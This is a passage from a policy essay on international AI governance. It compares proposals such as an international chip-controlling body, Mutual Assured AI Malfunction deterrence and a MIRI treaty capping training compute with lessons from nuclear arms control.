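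Emery-Xu and colleagues also revive the idea behind the Acheson–Lilienthal report, that one international body should do all the dangerous work. For AI, that body would control the supply of advanced chips. Inspectors would then only have to check that nobody else had many of them, not work out what each training run was for. If AI keeps getting cheaper to develop on a large scale, the body might also build a lead that discouraged others from trying.

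Whoever controlled this body would have enormous power, and countries outside the leading group would have good reason to fear that its strongest members would take it over. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest technical safeguards, such as training runs that cannot start until several governments have entered a key. They also suggest building the data centres where any major power could destroy them, much as the planners of 1946 wanted to spread atomic plants among countries. These safeguards might reassure governments once the body existed, but the companies that now lead, and their shareholders, would still need a reason to give up the technology.

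### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that, without any agreement, a country that saw a rival bidding for AI dominance would sabotage the project, for example with a cyberattack. If every country expected this, none would make the attempt. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

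Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is named after mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens a country with far more than the loss of its missiles, while MAIM mainly threatens it with the loss of its AI project. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected that a country would lose about as much by giving up the project voluntarily. Suppose success is worth *V*, the project costs *C*, and a rival would sabotage it with probability *q*. Going ahead is worth (1 − *q*)*V* − *C* and stopping is worth nothing, so the threat works only if *q* is greater than 1 − *C*/*V*. If success is worth 20 times the cost, the threat deters the developer only if it thinks sabotage is more than 95% likely. Threatening to destroy other things as well would deter more strongly, but would also bring the two countries closer to war.

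Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that MAIM would be useful even if it stopped nobody. A country that feared sabotage would have to spend money on protection, which would slow it down, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. They mainly mean fully autonomous AI research, as opposed to research in which AI assists people.

A rival would have to recognise that change from outside. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold warns that American officials might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack needlessly, or miss a better algorithm and do nothing. DeepSeek's January 2025 model did surprise officials in Washington. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such mistakes are a danger of any race to superintelligence, not of MAIM in particular. That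 is partly true, but a government that has prepared for sabotage and declared it legitimate is more likely to act on a false alarm.

METR's 2026 work strengthens Arnold's objection. METR needed staff interviews and access to unreleased models to estimate how much of Anthropic's faster progress came from AI, and a foreign intelligence service would have neither. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that deterrence works only if decision-makers already believe in it, and that better hardware and algorithms would probably make it temporary.

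### A treaty against superintelligence

Researchers at MIRI want governments to stop the race altogether. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have needed, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could go on using existing models. The ban would last until researchers could make superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

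To enforce this, the coalition would find the world's AI chips and put them under inspection. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s were worth about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the upper limit.

The limits on computing would become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could train it without permission. The agreement would therefore also ban some AI research. Scher and colleagues dislike this but think it practical, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary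 skills, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

That argument was stronger before AI did so much of the research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would require more invasive inspections. METR's evidence suggests that models may be close to that point.

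The political objection is at least as serious. Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed about 40 arms control treaties since 1868 and found no clear case of major powers accepting verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The 1972 ban on biological weapons doesn't qualify, because it had no system of verification and its leading members had nuclear weapons instead. Their list omits the partial test ban of 1963, but that treaty let the superpowers keep developing weapons through underground tests. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency measures and building up in stages. They would still have to solve the staging problem that the 1946 plans ran into.

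### Prepare early, and check the race

None of these designs is ready to adopt. The nuclear cases are more useful for practical advice, though each piece of advice has exceptions.

People who want to control a technology should prepare proposals before a shock makes governments willing to listen. Henry Stimson set out the problem of postwar control for Truman in April 1945, but Zaidi and Dafoe found little serious work on it before Hiroshima. Hardly anyone knew the bomb existed, and those who did were busy ending a war and founding the United Nations. By contrast, the partial test ban that the American, British and Soviet governments signed in 1963 had largely been written before the Cuban missile crisis. Scher and colleagues give the same reason for drafting their agreement now.

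Preparing a plan in advance can also lock in a mistake. The Acheson–Lilienthal report was the most thorough plan of its time, but it relied on denaturing, which did not work. The European Union's draft AI law of 2021 did not address models like GPT-3. It is therefore better to prepare several versions, as the Americans and British did with their full and partial test bans in 1962, to write down the technical assumptions behind each one, and to make any numbers in them easy to change.

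Before joining a race, a government or company should find out whether its rival is racing. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany had dropped out, and mistaken belief in a missile gap led the United States to build hundreds of missiles it did not need. But checking can give the wrong answer. The Soviet Union hid a huge biological weapons programme for years after Nixon had ended the American one. Spying can also make matters worse, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress in AI can usually steal some of it.

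The most useful precaution is to decide in advance what evidence would justify slowing down, and to have someone who does not run the programme judge whether that evidence has appeared. Groves ran the American bomb project and also judged the intelligence about Germany's. Even if the race is real, it is worth asking the rival whether it would stop too.

### Act in time, with limits that others can check

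Bush wanted to stop the 1952 hydrogen bomb test because nobody could undo it, and a ban on multiple-warhead missiles was practical only until the test flights ended. Acting early also helps because, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, countries accept limits more easily before one of them has a large lead to protect. In AI, the irreversible step may be publishing a model's parameters, since the developer can't recall the copies. That step may come earlier, when training ends, if the model is dangerous even inside the company.

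Acting can still help after the first chance has been missed. Five countries had tested nuclear weapons before the NPT opened for signature in 1968, but the treaty still helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states low. Acting early can also mean acting on a false alarm, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Someone facing a future hinge should identify the irreversible step, set a date for deciding before it, and start with a short pause that ends unless people renew it, so that little is lost if the alarm turns out to be false.

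Each side also has to be able to check that the other is keeping to a limit. The partial test ban succeeded because air samples could reveal a violation without inspectors. Röhrlich observes that governments adopted the nuclear rules they could agree on, not the most foolproof ones.

A quantity that is easy to count may not be the one that matters. SALT I limited missile launchers but not warheads, and both sides then added thousands of warheads. Limits on training compute could fail in the same way, as DeepSeek's cheaply trained model showed. Before adopting a limit, negotiators should ask how somebody could do the same harm while obeying it, and they should plan to revise the limit as new ways to do so appear.

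Some later technologies may offer nothing so easy to count. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, thinks that nuclear-style control suits AI that is dangerous, needs substantial resources to build, and depends on equipment that others can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but widely accessible, Vermeer suggests the rules for genetic engineering as a better model. These criteria would also help in choosing controls for other technologies. A biology laboratory needs no uranium mine or giant data centre, so the best place to check may be its suppliers. One existing proposal would have companies that make DNA to order screen their customers' requests.

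### Give experts a standing route to power

Neither Szilard's 1945 petition nor Fermi and Rabi's 1949 pledge got a hearing from Truman. Zaidi and Dafoe note that scientists who warned of a Soviet bomb within a few years were more accurate than Groves, but they were outside the president's inner circle and could only react to its decisions. Politicians also found them easy to dismiss. Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist" after meeting him in October 1945, and the diplomat George Kennan thought the atomic scientists were as politically innocent as small children.

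Yet access to secret information did not make experts right, and an expert whom no colleague can challenge can mislead a government more than an outsider can. Groves had better access than almost anyone, and he used secret information to win arguments with people who could not see it. Oppenheimer was the only member of the 1946 group who knew much about atomic weapons, so his colleagues could not easily challenge his faith in denaturing.

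Most of the people who understand the leading AI models work for the companies that sell them, so their advice may suit their employers even when it is sincere. The British and American AI institutes partly solve this problem by employing their own specialists, but they still depend on developers' consent. A standing route would give such a body the right to examine unreleased models. It would also let members who disagree with the body's conclusions explain why directly to the president or prime minister and to the legislature, so that no single official could hold back their objections, as Groves did with Szilard's petition.
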